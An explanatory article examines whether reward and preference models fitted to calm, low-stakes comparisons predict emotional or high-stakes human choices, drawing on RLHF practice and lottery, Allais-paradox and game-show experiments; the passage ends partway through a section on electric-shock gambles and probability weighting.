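# How well learned preference models predict emotional and high-stakes human choices

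## What preference models learn and how emotion or stakes could mislead them

A preference model is a statistical model fitted to choices people have made between options. Given a new pair of options, it predicts which one a person will choose. Economists fit such models to choices between gambles, medical researchers to choices between treatments, and AI developers to choices between two replies from a chat assistant. A reward model is a preference model that gives each response a score, which developers use to train an AI system or select among its outputs.

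Preference models learn mostly from choices people make at a screen with little to gain or lose. But the people whose choices they predict may be frightened, in pain, or making a decision they will live with for years. Whether the predictions remain accurate depends on whether fear or large consequences change what people choose and, if so, whether the model predicts the change. Whether the model should reflect that change is a separate, moral question.

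### From comparisons to scores

Most reward models rest on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each option has a score, r, and the probability that a person prefers option A to option B is the logistic function of the difference between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

In the Bradley–Terry model, two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. Option A's chance rises to 73% if it leads by one point, 88% if it leads by two, and 95% if it leads by three. If A trails by one point, its chance is 27%. The model therefore predicts that people will sometimes pick the option they like less, and will do so more often when the scores are close.

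Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that developers build a reward model by adding a small layer to a language model, which turns a prompt and a reply into a single number. They use the model to score the reply a rater chose and the one the rater rejected, then adjust it to reduce a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the rater's choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the model gave the chosen reply a probability of 73%, and 1.31 if it gave 27%. Over many thousands of comparisons, these adjustments push the scores towards whatever the raters tended to prefer.

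Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding ten points to every reply's score changes nothing. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, a causal analysis of reward models, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) note that the amount added can even differ between prompts without changing the fit. The best reply to a question about a mild rash can therefore have the same score as the best reply to a question about chest pain. Much more may depend on the second answer, but the comparisons give no reason to score the two differently. Raters often answer on a graded scale, from "much better" to "much worse", but developers usually reduce each answer to a winner and a loser before training, which discards some of the strength of the preference.

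In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the assistant generates replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant to produce replies that score higher. Later assistants followed the pattern of OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022), which used about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning. A simpler way to use a reward model is to pick the best of several replies. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the assistant directly on the comparisons, with the Bradley–Terry formula built into the training objective.

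By 2026, RLHF is one stage in a much longer training process. Much of reinforcement learning now uses mathematics and programming problems, whose answers a computer can check. Reward models are still used for qualities that can't be checked this way, such as tone, format, clarity and how much sympathy to show. In Lambert's account of DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, the last training stage combines reasoning problems with reward models for general preferences. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data among the material for reinforcement learning. Lambert illustrates style with two replies to a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. One tells the user to practise, sleep and stop overthinking. The other acknowledges the stress and suggests a single run-through before resting. Which reply an assistant learns to write depends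 on the preferences of raters who did not have a presentation to give themselves.

The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes reward models as proxies for what a system's designers want, which is a larger role than forecasting choices. If a model predicts that a person will choose A, further choices can show the prediction to be wrong. But choice data alone cannot settle whether an AI system should act on the prediction, because that depends on which wishes ought to count, including whether a patient's wishes while in pain should override their earlier ones.

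### Who makes the comparisons

Lambert calls the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of the process, and knows of no open model as of 2026 whose developers have released both their full human preference data and the methods behind it. The largest recent releases come from the chip maker NVIDIA. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), two contractors, Scale AI and Translated, managed more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions, with three to five annotators comparing the replies in each sample. The final label is the rounded average of the three scores that agree most. If those three differed by more than two points, the compilers excluded the sample, reasoning that the task was too subjective or that annotators had missed something. This is a sensible way to get clean labels, but if some of the disagreement came from differences in the annotators' mood or circumstances,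 the rule also removed some evidence of that.

Commercial developers mostly buy their comparisons. Lambert describes a smallish contract as costing around $500,000 and running for about six weeks, with weekly batches of data and detailed written instructions for raters on what to favour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 states that the company engages workers through data work platforms for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Its short passage on these workers covers fair pay and wellness standards, but not how the workers feel while choosing or what is at stake for them in the choice.

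Ordinary users supply comparisons too. *Lecture 8*, from Lambert's course based on the textbook, shows ChatGPT giving a user two replies side by side, and other products offering a thumbs up or down. Anthropic may train on chats when users send this kind of feedback or otherwise allow it. A growing share of comparisons comes from language models in place of human raters, though the mix behind the leading assistants is not public. A reward model fitted to those labels predicts another model's judgments, so how well it predicts human choices depends on how closely those judgments match them.

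Raters are usually pictured as calm people with nothing at stake. Paid raters do have little at stake in the answers they compare, since someone who compares two answers about chemotherapy for a data contractor will not undergo the chemotherapy. The rater may worry about keeping the job, but that worry is about the contractor's approval, not about which treatment is better. Users who give feedback may have more at stake, because they may have asked about a real diagnosis or a real debt.

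The assumption that raters are calm is much less secure. A Guardian investigation of contract workers who rate Google's AI products, quoted in casilli.fr's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025), describes a rater who had to finish dozens of tasks a day at ten minutes each and said the pressure caused spirals of anxiety and panic attacks. The newspaper spoke to ten current and former employees of one contractor, so its report doesn't show how common this is. A few research teams have asked raters directly. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), the paper on DeepMind's assistant Sparrow, reports a survey of raters' well-being after tasks that exposed them to harmful language. In one such task, 13 of 209 raters (6.2%) said they were more negatively affected than by similar work without harmful language. The same paper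 cites an earlier study of toxicity labelling in which 62.3% of raters reported a larger negative effect than from other language tasks. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Anthropic's researchers surveyed reviewers' feelings, at first after every ten tasks, using items from standard psychological scales of positive and negative emotion.

This evidence is about people who worked with unpleasant material or under unusual pressure. It does not show that raters in general are distressed, or that distress changed any comparison, but it does mean that we cannot treat raters' calm as a documented fact. A standard reward model takes only the prompt and the reply as input, so it has no information about whether a rater was panicking or calm when making a comparison. Lambert lists as open questions whether preferences collected at work carry over to users at all, and whether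 hours of repetitive labelling change the labeller's own preferences.

### Four ways a fitted model can fail

Suppose a reward model fitted to comparisons about recipes, essays and code has to score replies to a person describing a panic attack. The prompts are new to the model, but people's preferences about such replies may be unchanged. If so, the problem is coverage shift. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar state the condition that prevents it: every combination of the features that matter to raters must have some chance of appearing in the data, though the exact texts need not recur. If every sad prompt in the data came with two gentle replies, the comparisons can't show whether sad people prefer gentleness. Some gaps are deliberate. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) used prompts and responses from which an earlier effort had removed harmful content, illegal activities and profanity, a reasonable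 precaution that also leaves out much of what people write in a crisis. The remedy for coverage shift is to collect comparisons on the missing material. Calm raters can provide them, because coverage shift by definition involves no change in preferences.

A person's preference between the same two replies can change with their condition. Someone who likes to see every option when calm may want a single instruction when frightened. This state-dependent preference is a case of what *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls hidden context, which is anything that affects a rater's judgement without being an input to the model. The paper's experiment with chat data concerned raters who had followed different instructions, some looking for helpfulness and some for harmlessness, so it applies to emotion only by analogy.

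Data from users are also harder to interpret because the person who judges the replies wrote the prompt. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask about niche topics and also prefer answers full of jargon. A model fitted to their feedback cannot separate the effect of the topic from the effect of the user's expertise. Frightened users pose the same problem. If nearly all the feedback on questions about chest pain comes from people who have chest pain, the model will predict that a calm medical student who types the same words wants the same kind of reply.

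Stress might instead make choices noisier without changing preferences. The Bradley–Terry formula can include this effect if the score difference is multiplied by a number, β, for choice consistency. With a one-point lead, the higher-scored option has a 73% chance of being chosen at β = 1, 62% at β = 0.5 and 50% at β = 0. As long as β stays above zero, that option remains the more likely choice, so a fall in consistency makes a model overconfident but doesn't make it predict the wrong option. A drop from 73% to 27% therefore needs another explanation.

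A model can also fail at large stakes when the chooser's preferences and consistency are both steady, because it may contain a wrong assumption about how value grows with the stakes. Suppose a person values x dollars at 1 − e^(−x/100), a curve that is almost straight for small sums and flattens out for large ones. This person values a certain $4 at 0.039 and an even chance of $10 at 0.048, and so leans towards the gamble. If the payoffs are a hundred times larger, the certain $400 is worth 0.98 and the even chance of $1,000 only 0.50, so the person takes the sure money. A model that scores options in proportion to their average payoff fits the small choices very well, where the curve is nearly straight, but fails badly on the large ones. If it gave the small gamble a 60% chance of being chosen, it predicts the large gamble with near certainty, because the difference between its scores grows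 a hundredfold with the payoffs.

A useful way to tell these failures apart is to give the same people the same pairs of options in both states, including pairs that differ in how strongly calm people prefer one option. The table shows the share choosing A for three invented pairs in which calm people put A ahead by 2 points, ahead by 1, and behind by 0.5.

| State of the chooser | A ahead by 2 | A ahead by 1 | A behind by 0.5 |
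| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calm | 88% | 73% | 38% |
| Stressed, consistency halved | 73% | 62% | 44% |
| Stressed, A worth half a point less | 82% | 62% | 27% |

Both explanations predict 62% for the middle pair, so an experiment with only that pair could not distinguish them. The right-hand pair can, because noise raises its share towards 50% while a loss of value in A lowers it. If coverage shift were the only cause, the stressed row would match the calm row, and the model would be equally wrong about calm and stressed people on these pairs.

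Repeating questions also helps distinguish differences between people from noise. If stress turns half the group towards B and leaves the other half favouring A, each by one point, the group splits 50–50, which looks like pure noise. Yet a person asked twice would give the same answer about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for someone choosing at random.

An experimenter can test the assumption about value by raising the payoffs and changing nothing else. If the model predicts well again once its training data include large payoffs, the problem was that the earlier data didn't cover them. If no setting of its parameters fits both small and large payoffs, the assumed curve is wrong. But raising the payoffs can also change how the person feels, because a big enough gamble is frightening. A person who turns cautious at $1,000 may have a value curve that flattens or may be scared, and their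 high-stakes choices look the same either way. To separate the two explanations, the experimenter has to measure the person's emotional state or induce stress while keeping the sums small.

### Calm and stressed choices in one dataset

Suppose that a calm person scores A one point above B and chooses it 73% of the time. Under stress the same person scores A one point below B and chooses it 27% of the time. A developer gathers comparisons of A and B, 95% of them from calm people and 5% from stressed people, without noting who was in which state. (The figures are illustrative and come from no experiment.) The share choosing A is

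0.95 × 73.1% + 0.05 × 26.9% = 70.8%

and the fitted model reproduces it with a score difference of about +0.89.

On fresh comparisons from the same mixture, this model predicts that 71% of people will choose A, and 71% do, so its calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, is perfect. When only stressed people make the choice, the model still predicts 71%, but 27% choose A. It is off by 44 points and wrong about which option most of them prefer. Its average penalty per comparison, calculated as in training, is now 0.99, which is worse than the 0.69 it would get by always answering 50%.

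Collecting more data from the same mixture doesn't correct the estimate for stressed people. With 100 comparisons, the estimate of A's share is uncertain by about 9 percentage points either way. The uncertainty falls to 0.9 points with 10,000 comparisons and 0.09 with a million, but the estimate converges on 70.8%, which is the share for the whole mixture.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a general version of this for models, assuming unlimited data and randomly chosen pairs. They show that Bradley–Terry fitting ranks options by Borda count, a quantity from voting theory. An option's Borda count is its average probability of winning against the others, taken over all the hidden contexts in the mixture, so it depends hardly at all on the margin of each win. In the example, if stress put A 25 points behind B instead of one, the fitted prediction would fall only from 71% to 69%, and A would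 stay the favourite. Averaging the scores would favour B by 0.30 points, assuming that points mean the same thing in both states, which is debatable. The paper illustrates the problem with an assistant for college applicants. Most of its users are well-off and prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from poor families. Training on their feedback leads the assistant to mention the grant less, which is slightly convenient for the majority but a serious loss for the students who need the money. People in acute distress could be a similar minority in the feedback to a chat assistant, with more at stake in the reply.

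Recording people's emotional state when they make each comparison does help. About 500 of 10,000 comparisons come from stressed people, enough to estimate their 27% to within 4 points, so the developer in the example already had the necessary data and lacked only a label. Sometimes the prompt can serve as the label, because fear often shows in how people write. A reward model can learn from this if frightened people also judged the replies. If relaxed contractors judged them instead, the model learns what those contractors think frightened people should hear.

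Without any label, a developer can still look for signs of missing information. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a range of possible scores for each reply instead of a single score. A wide range marks replies on which raters' preferences conflict. The method detected the conflict in their mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. It might also produce wide ranges when calm and stressed raters disagree, but those ranges would not identify stress as the cause.

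## Lotteries paid at up to a hundred times the usual stakes

The most direct way to test whether large stakes change people's choices is to offer them a set of gambles, then offer the same gambles with every prize multiplied. Few researchers have done this with real money, because it is expensive. *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* (Holt and Laury, 2002) reports such an experiment with 212 people at three American universities, most of them students, in which one participant was paid $391.65.

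The menu has ten rows, each a choice between two lotteries. Option A pays $2.00 or $1.60, and option B pays $3.85 or $0.10. In row 1 each option has a 10% chance of paying its higher prize, in row 2 a 20% chance, and so on up to row 10, where both pay the higher prize for certain. Option A, the safe one, pays an average of $1.17 more than B in row 1 and $1.85 less in row 10. Someone who cares only about the average payoff chooses A in the first four rows and B in the last six. A more cautious person chooses A in more rows, so the number of safe choices measures risk aversion. After each paid menu, the experimenters drew one row at random and played the lottery the participant had chosen in that row for money.

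In the main sessions, 175 people filled in this menu and then a version with prizes 20 times as large. Of these, 25 played for the larger prizes only in imagination, 57 played only for cash, and 93 did the imaginary version and then the cash version. The participants then filled in the original menu again. Two smaller groups went through the full sequence, one with prizes multiplied by 50 and the other by 90.

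| Prizes | Option A pays | Option B pays | People playing for cash | Average safe choices, imagined | Average safe choices, cash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | $2.00 or $1.60 | $3.85 or $0.10 | 175 | not asked | 5.2 |
| 20 times | $40 or $32 | $77 or $2 | 150 | 4.9 | 6.0 |
| 50 times | $100 or $80 | $192.50 or $5 | 19 | 5.1 | 6.8 |
| 90 times | $180 or $144 | $346.50 or $9 | 18 | 5.3 | 7.2 |

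At the original stakes, 40% of people in the main sessions made six or more safe choices. The share was still 40% when the prizes were 20 times as large but imaginary, and it rose to 62% when they were real. Of the 150 people who played for the larger cash prizes, 84 were more cautious than they had been at the original stakes and 20 were less cautious. The average number of safe choices rose further at 50 and 90 times the original stakes, but those groups had only 19 and 18 people, so the exact figures are uncertain. Six of the 18 people at 90 times the stakes chose B only in the last row, where it paid $346.50 for certain, which avoided any chance of ending up with $9.

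When the prizes went back to a few dollars, the average in the main sessions fell back to 5.3 safe choices, and how much people had just won had almost no effect on their choices. People's choices do shift with the stakes, but Holt and Laury did not measure how anyone felt, so their data can't separate the effect of nervousness from that of a value curve that flattens as prizes grow.

### What a model fitted to small prizes predicts

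Economists often model choices like these with constant relative risk aversion, which gives x dollars the value

u(x) = x^(1−r) / (1−r)

A person with r = 0 cares only about the average payoff, and a higher r means more caution. (At r = 1 the formula is replaced by the logarithm of x.) If every prize is multiplied by k, then

u(kx) = k^(1−r) × u(x)

The factor k^(1−r) is the same for every prize, so it multiplies the expected utilities of A and B equally and doesn't change which is higher in any row. The person therefore switches at the same row. For example, a person with r = 0.5 values A at 2.71 and B at 2.61 in row 6, and A at 2.74 and B at 2.94 in row 7, so they make six safe choices. Prizes 20 times as large multiply all four values by about 4.5, and the person still makes six safe choices.

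Allowing for noise doesn't rescue the model. Suppose the expected utilities of A and B serve as their scores in the Bradley–Terry model. In row 6, where A is slightly better, the person with r = 0.5 picks A 53% of the time at the original stakes, 61% at 20 times and 72% at 90 times. In row 7, where B is better, the probability of picking A falls from 45% to 29% and then to 13%. Larger prizes make these choices sharper in both directions. The average number of safe choices does creep up, from 5.5 to 5.8, because the person slips less often, but it can never pass six. The cash groups at 50 and 90 times averaged 6.8 and 7.2. (If r is above 1, the differences shrink as the prizes grow, and the choices become noisier.)

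Holt and Laury used a slightly different noise rule, in which the probability of choosing a lottery depends on the ratio of the two expected utilities. The factor k^(1−r) cancels in this ratio, so the model predicts the same choice frequencies at every prize level. The model fits well at any one level, which helps explain why economists who worked only with small prizes had found it so useful.

Another standard curve errs in the opposite direction, predicting too many safe choices at high stakes. Under constant absolute risk aversion, the value of x dollars is −e^(−ax), which has the same shape as the flattening curve in the earlier example of a gamble for $10 and for $1,000. With a = 0.2, it predicts five safe choices at the original stakes, close to the observed 5.2. With prizes 20 times as large, it predicts nine, but people made six. The two curves give similar predictions at the original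 stakes, so data from those gambles alone would provide little reason to prefer one to the other. Their predictions differ by four safe choices at the higher stakes, and neither matches what people chose.

Holt and Laury then fitted a curve that contains both of the others as special cases:

u(x) = (1 − e^(−a·x^(1−r))) / a

Their estimates were r = 0.269 and a = 0.029. These imply relative risk aversion of about 0.30 for $2, 0.58 for $40 and 1.21 for $180, whereas the first model holds it constant. With r, a and a third parameter for noise, the model closely matches the average choices at all four prize levels, although it slightly understates the caution of the 90-fold group. One stable set of preferences could therefore have produced the whole pattern, with no change in the chooser's state. But the estimates came from these same choices, including the high-stakes ones, so the close match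 is not evidence that a model trained on $2 gambles would have predicted what people do with $180.

### The order of the menus

Everyone who played for large prizes in 2002 had already filled in the menu for small ones. Harrison, Johnson and colleagues (2005), in a comment also titled *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, pointed out that this earlier experience with the task might partly explain the extra caution. They recruited 178 students at the University of South Carolina. Of these, 123 filled in the original menu and then a version with prizes ten times as large, while the other 55 filled in only the version with larger prizes.

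Average caution, measured as the r of constant relative risk aversion, was 0.37 at the original stakes. With the larger prizes, it was 0.74 for people who faced them second and 0.57 for people who faced them first. On these figures, a little over half of the apparent effect of stakes was real, and the rest came from the order of the menus. Harrison and colleagues accepted that people become more cautious as the prizes grow, but disputed the size of the effect.

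In a reply with the same title (2005), Holt and Laury described a rerun with 216 students at the University of Virginia. Most of them filled in a single menu, so no earlier menu could affect their choices. Those playing for the original cash prizes made 5.7 safe choices on average, and those playing for 20 times as much made 6.7. With imaginary prizes, the averages were 5.6 and 5.7. A further 48 students filled in both cash menus in the old order, and their average rose from 6.1 to 7.1, also an increase of one safe choice. The tests did not clearly show whether seeing the small prizes first had made people more cautious about the large ones.

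The rerun rules out order as the full explanation for the effect of stakes, although order may exaggerate that effect in some designs. In the South Carolina data, having already encountered the menu changed people's estimated caution almost as much as a tenfold rise in the prizes did. This matters for preference models because many datasets of human choices come from people who answer long runs of similar questions, and a model fitted to those choices will also learn any effect the run has on the answers.

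### A sure prize worth a month's income

A few hundred dollars does not change an American business student's life. In *How Real is Hypothetical?*, Gneezy, Halevy and colleagues (2024) came closer to life-changing stakes by running their experiment with 955 university students in Nairobi, where research money buys more. They used a pair of choices that the French economist Maurice Allais devised in 1953, in which X stands for a sum of money.

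In the first pair, option A pays X for certain. Option B has a 10% chance of paying 5X, an 89% chance of paying X, and a 1% chance of paying nothing.

In the second pair, option A has an 11% chance of paying X, and option B has a 10% chance of paying 5X. Otherwise, each pays nothing.

According to expected utility theory, a person should choose A both times or B both times. In the first pair the two options share an 89% chance of X, and in the second they share an 89% chance of nothing. The independence axiom, one of the assumptions behind the theory, requires people to ignore whatever two options have in common. If the shared part is removed, the same comparison is left in each pair, and A is better exactly when

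0.11 u(X) > 0.10 u(5X) + 0.01 u(0)

Many people nevertheless take the sure money in the first pair and the long shot for the larger prize in the second, a combination known as the Allais paradox. Allais thought it depends on large sums, because certainty matters most when the prize is big compared with what a person owns.

Other researchers had tested the Allais paradox many times, but when they paid participants, the amounts were small. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko, in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, pooled 83 experiments from 30 studies and called the paradox a fragile finding, more likely to appear when payoffs are high and hypothetical. It was still unclear whether it would appear when people could win large amounts of real money.

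In Nairobi, X was either 100 Kenyan shillings (about $0.80) or 10,000 shillings (about $80). The larger sum equalled the median student's monthly income and made 5X about $400, or four to five months' income. Students who played for money answered only one of the two questions, because answering both and being paid for one at random would have made the sure prize uncertain. Students with imaginary prizes answered both. Each group had about 160 people.

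| Prizes | First pair: chose A, the sure prize | Second pair: chose A, the likelier prize | Gap in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small, real | 14.8% | 5.1% | 9.8 |
| Large, real | 56.0% | 31.8% | 24.1 |
| Small, imagined | 27.5% | 10.6% | 16.9 |
| Large, imagined | 47.8% | 17.0% | 30.8 |

With real prizes a hundred times as large, the share taking the sure money nearly quadrupled, and the share taking the safer option in the second pair rose sixfold. The gap between the pairs, which is zero if everyone follows the independence axiom, widened from 9.8 to 24.1 percentage points (calculated from unrounded shares). The students departed further from the theory even though they took longer over the large real prizes, 184 seconds on average against 155. Some economists had expected large stakes to make people think harder and so follow the theory more closely.

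The sure prize itself seems to have become more appealing at the higher stakes. A loss of consistency alone, which pulls every share towards 50%, does not fit these figures. If it were just large enough to lift the second pair from 5.1% to 31.8%, it would lift the first pair from 14.8% to only 39%, well short of the observed 56%.

The flexible curve that reconciled the American data with expected utility theory cannot explain these choices. If a Bradley–Terry model uses expected utility as the score, the difference between the scores of A and B is identical in the two pairs, so the model must predict the same share of safe choices in both. This holds for any curve u, even if every student has a different one. Fitting the model to more choices over large prizes would improve its overall average, but because its assumed form is wrong, it still could not predict 56% in one pair and 32% in the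 other.

Other models of risky choice can produce the pattern. In rank-dependent utility, people weigh outcomes by a distorted version of the probabilities. Write π(p) for the weight a person gives to a chance p of doing at least that well, v for the value of money, and set v(0) = 0. Gneezy and colleagues show that a person makes the Allais choices when

1 + (1 − π(0.99)) / π(0.10) > v(5X) / v(X) > π(0.11) / π(0.10)

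If people take probabilities at face value, both ends of the range equal 1.1, so no ratio can lie between them and the paradox can't occur. Suppose instead, for illustration, that a person treats 99% as if it were 91%, 10% as if it were 19%, and 11% as if it were 20%. The upper end is then about 1.47 and the lower end 1.05. For small sums, 5X is worth nearly five times as much as X, which is far above the range, so the person goes for the larger prize both times. For large sums, the value curve flattens and the ratio of the two values falls into the range. The person then takes the sure prize in the first pair but goes for the larger prize in the second. The person's preferences are the same throughout, but a model fitted to small prizes would have had almost no examples of this pattern.

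Gneezy and colleagues did not fit any of these models to the students' choices. They also did not record emotion, so we can't tell from the data whether fear of losing a guaranteed month's income influenced those choices.

Whether a model should reproduce the Allais pattern depends on whether one accepts the independence axiom as a rule of rational choice. If one does, the students who would make both Allais choices are making a mistake, and a system that advises them should not copy it. Allais held that certainty can reasonably have its own value when the sum is large. Greater caution over large prizes is easier to defend than the Allais pattern, because it violates no axiom and a month's income matters a good deal to a student.

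### When imagined stakes are close enough

Few researchers could afford to collect thousands of choices over real prizes of this size. They can instead pay small sums or ask people to imagine large ones, but the two big-prize experiments give conflicting evidence about which is the better substitute.

In Nairobi, choices over large imagined prizes were clearly better than choices over small real ones at predicting how many people play safe when large prizes are real. In the first pair, the predictions from imagined prizes were within 8 points of the actual result, while those from small real prizes were off by 41. In the second pair, the errors were 15 and 27 points. Median decision times were also closer, at 136 seconds for large imagined prizes and 137 for large real ones, compared with 118 for small real ones. The evidence is weaker for predicting the size of the paradox. The error was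 6.7 points with imagined prizes and 14.3 with small real ones, but the difference between those errors was far from significant (p = 0.53). Gneezy and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment by Kühberger and colleagues (2002), in which prizes grew 25-fold and imagined choices again predicted better.

In the American data, choices for large imagined prizes predicted choices for large cash prizes no better than choices for small cash prizes did. In 2005, the groups given a single menu made an average of 6.7 safe choices with large cash prizes, 5.7 with large imagined prizes, and 5.7 with small cash prizes. In 2002, the large imagined prizes were a slightly worse guide than the small cash prizes. Holt and Laury concluded that people facing hypothetical choices cannot imagine how they would behave with a lot of money at stake.

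Prizes grew 90-fold in one experiment and 100-fold in the other, so the size of the increase can't explain why the results differ. The Nairobi prizes were much larger relative to income, so participants may have found them easier to take seriously even when they were imaginary. A single question that includes a sure prize may also be easier to imagine than ten rows of probabilities. The experiments differ in too many ways to choose between these explanations.

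The studies agree that raising imaginary prizes changed people's choices less than raising real ones did, either in the same direction or hardly at all. In the Virginia rerun, the number of safe choices rose by 0.1 with imaginary prizes and by 1.0 with cash. In Nairobi, the share of students who took the sure prize rose by 20 percentage points when the imagined sums grew and by 41 when the real sums grew. A model fitted to imagined high-stakes choices would therefore probably understate how cautious people become when the stakes are real.

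Other studies have concluded that real payment makes little difference. In the best-known recent example, Hackethal and colleagues (2023) gave 1,480 private investors, professional investors and students four standard risk tasks online, including Holt and Laury's menu. Some participants received only a flat fee, while others also received the outcome of one of their choices. Average choices did not differ significantly between the two groups in ten of the twelve comparisons. Both exceptions were on Holt and Laury's menu, where students and professional investors were slightly more cautious when their choices affected their pay.

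This result is compatible with the larger effect at high stakes. The top prize on the menu was €46.20 for investors and a quarter of that for students, and the researchers did not claim that their result extends to large sums. Holt and Laury's rerun had also found almost no difference at the original stakes (5.7 safe choices with cash, 5.6 without). But the investors' prizes were about twelve times the original American ones in nominal terms, and the private investors still behaved the same with and without payment, perhaps because €46 is not much money to them.

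Fitzgerald (2026), in *Identifying the impact of hypothetical stakes on experimental outcomes and treatment effects*, gives a more general reason for caution about such null results. Average choices can be similar with real and imaginary consequences even when the effect of a change, such as larger prizes or a new product label, is not. Researchers who want to measure such an effect therefore need to know whether the effect itself is the same in both conditions. In the Nairobi data, averaged over small and large prizes, 38% of students took the sure prize when the money was imaginary and 35% when it was real. Yet raising the prizes had twice as large an effect when the money was real. Students who imagined small prizes were too cautious and those who imagined large ones were not cautious enough, so the two errors nearly cancelled in the average.

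Fitzgerald's distinction means that a preference model can be right about the average choice and wrong about how choices respond to stakes. Paid raters have little at stake in the answers they compare, much like people imagining a large prize. None of these studies had people compare replies from a chat assistant, so it is unknown whether raters' errors would resemble those in the lotteries. The same doubt applies to surveys about who should receive a kidney and to neural networks trained on small gambles.

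### Contestants playing for hundreds of thousands of euros

Television game shows have offered larger stakes than any laboratory experiment. In *Deal or No Deal*, a contestant owns one of 26 closed briefcases, each holding a different sum, and opens the others in stages. After each stage, a "banker" offers a guaranteed sum for the contestant's briefcase, and the contestant either accepts it or plays on. In their paper *Deal or No Deal?*, Post, van den Assem and colleagues (2008) studied the decisions of 151 contestants in the Netherlands, Germany and the United States. In the Dutch version, the average prize was about €400,000 and the top prize was €5 million.

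Most of these contestants showed only moderate risk aversion, and many turned down offers of at least 70% of the average remaining prize when that average was above €100,000. If caution kept rising with the stakes as it did in Holt and Laury's experiment, they should have taken the first reasonable offer. The Dutch contestants did stop earlier than the Germans and Americans, who played for much less, but the countries also differ in wealth and in how producers chose the contestants.

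To isolate the effect of the prize money, Post and colleagues staged the game in a lecture hall in Rotterdam with a host, cameras and an audience. Forty students played for an average prize of about €40, and forty others for about €400. Both groups stopped, on average, in round 6.9. An expected utility model fitted to the €40 games implied that caution rises steeply with the stakes, so it would have predicted much more cautious play at €400. The usual model failed to predict the change in the lottery menus, but a model flexible enough to account for stakes can also err by predicting a change that doesn't occur, as this one did.

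Luck earlier in the game did affect contestants' choices. Dutch contestants with middling luck took the banker's offer in 31% of their decisions, compared with 14% for those who had just lost most of the large prizes and 25% for those who had done unusually well. Bad luck also lowers the sums at stake within a game, and the expected utility model treated the effect of luck as an effect of stakes. When Post and colleagues used a model in which contestants judge outcomes against what they had recently expected to win, the share of Dutch decisions classified correctly rose from 76% to 85%. They measured this on the same decisions they had used to fit the models, so it is not a test on new contestants, but the improvement appeared in all three countries.

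The size of the prize alone is therefore not enough to predict a choice in a lottery. A model that receives only the remaining prizes and the offer will make the same prediction for two contestants in the same position, even if one of them has just lost the chance to win a fortune. This resembles a state-dependent preference, except that the game leaves a record of the relevant history, which a model can use. Disappointment may be part of the explanation, and Post and colleagues describe clear symptoms of distress among the students in Rotterdam. However, they did not measure this distress, and a contestant could also calmly refuse an offer because it looks poor next to the earlier ones.

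The expected prize of one Dutch contestant, Frank, fell from €102,006 to €2,508 when he opened one briefcase. Two rounds later he refused a guaranteed €6,000 for an even chance of €10 or €10,000, and he won €10. An accurate model of Frank's choices should predict that refusal, but a financial adviser acting in his interest would have told him to take the €6,000.

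## Electric shocks and drug side effects as outcomes of a gamble

The lotteries so far paid out money, as most gambles in research do. A patient who chooses between two drugs is also gambling, but the possible outcomes include side effects such as insomnia or memory loss. Psychologists call outcomes that arouse strong feelings affect-rich. Modest sums of money are affect-poor by comparison, because winning or losing them arouses weaker feelings. These feelings come from the possible outcomes of the choice, unlike stress with an unrelated cause.

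Suppose someone would pay 20 francs to avoid a bout of diarrhoea. If people treat a risk of diarrhoea like the same risk of losing 20 francs, a model fitted to money gambles can predict choices between drugs once it has a price for each side effect. Otherwise, its predictions can be wrong even when every price is right.

### Paying to avoid a shock

Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues (2001), in *Risk as Feelings*, argued that people's emotional reactions to a risk often differ from their own assessment of it. Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, proposed that strong feelings make people less sensitive to probability, so that they react strongly to the difference between no chance of a shock and some chance, but much less to the difference between a small chance and a large one.

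In their first experiment, 40 people imagined choosing between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. Seven of the 20 people offered a certain prize chose the kiss, compared with 14 of the other 20, who had only a 1% chance of receiving the prize they chose. Expected utility theory doesn't allow this switch, because cutting both chances to 1% divides both expected utilities by 100, so the same option remains better. Another experiment found that people were only weakly sensitive to the probability of receiving a coupon towards a summer holiday in Europe.

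In the shock experiment, participants said how much they would pay to avoid a risk. To avoid a possible $20 loss, the median participant would pay $1 if the chance was 1% and $18 if it was 99%. For a short, painful but harmless electric shock, the median payments were $7 and $10. So the shock seemed much worse than the cash loss when both were unlikely, but less bad when both were almost certain.

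Distorted probabilities, which can explain the Allais paradox, can also describe this pattern. One common formula for the decision weight w(p) that a person gives to a probability p is

w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

The parameter γ measures sensitivity to probability. With γ = 1 and δ = 1, the weight equals the probability. As γ falls towards zero, the curve flattens until all probabilities between 0 and 1 have almost the same weight. A higher δ raises the whole curve, which means more caution when the outcomes are losses.

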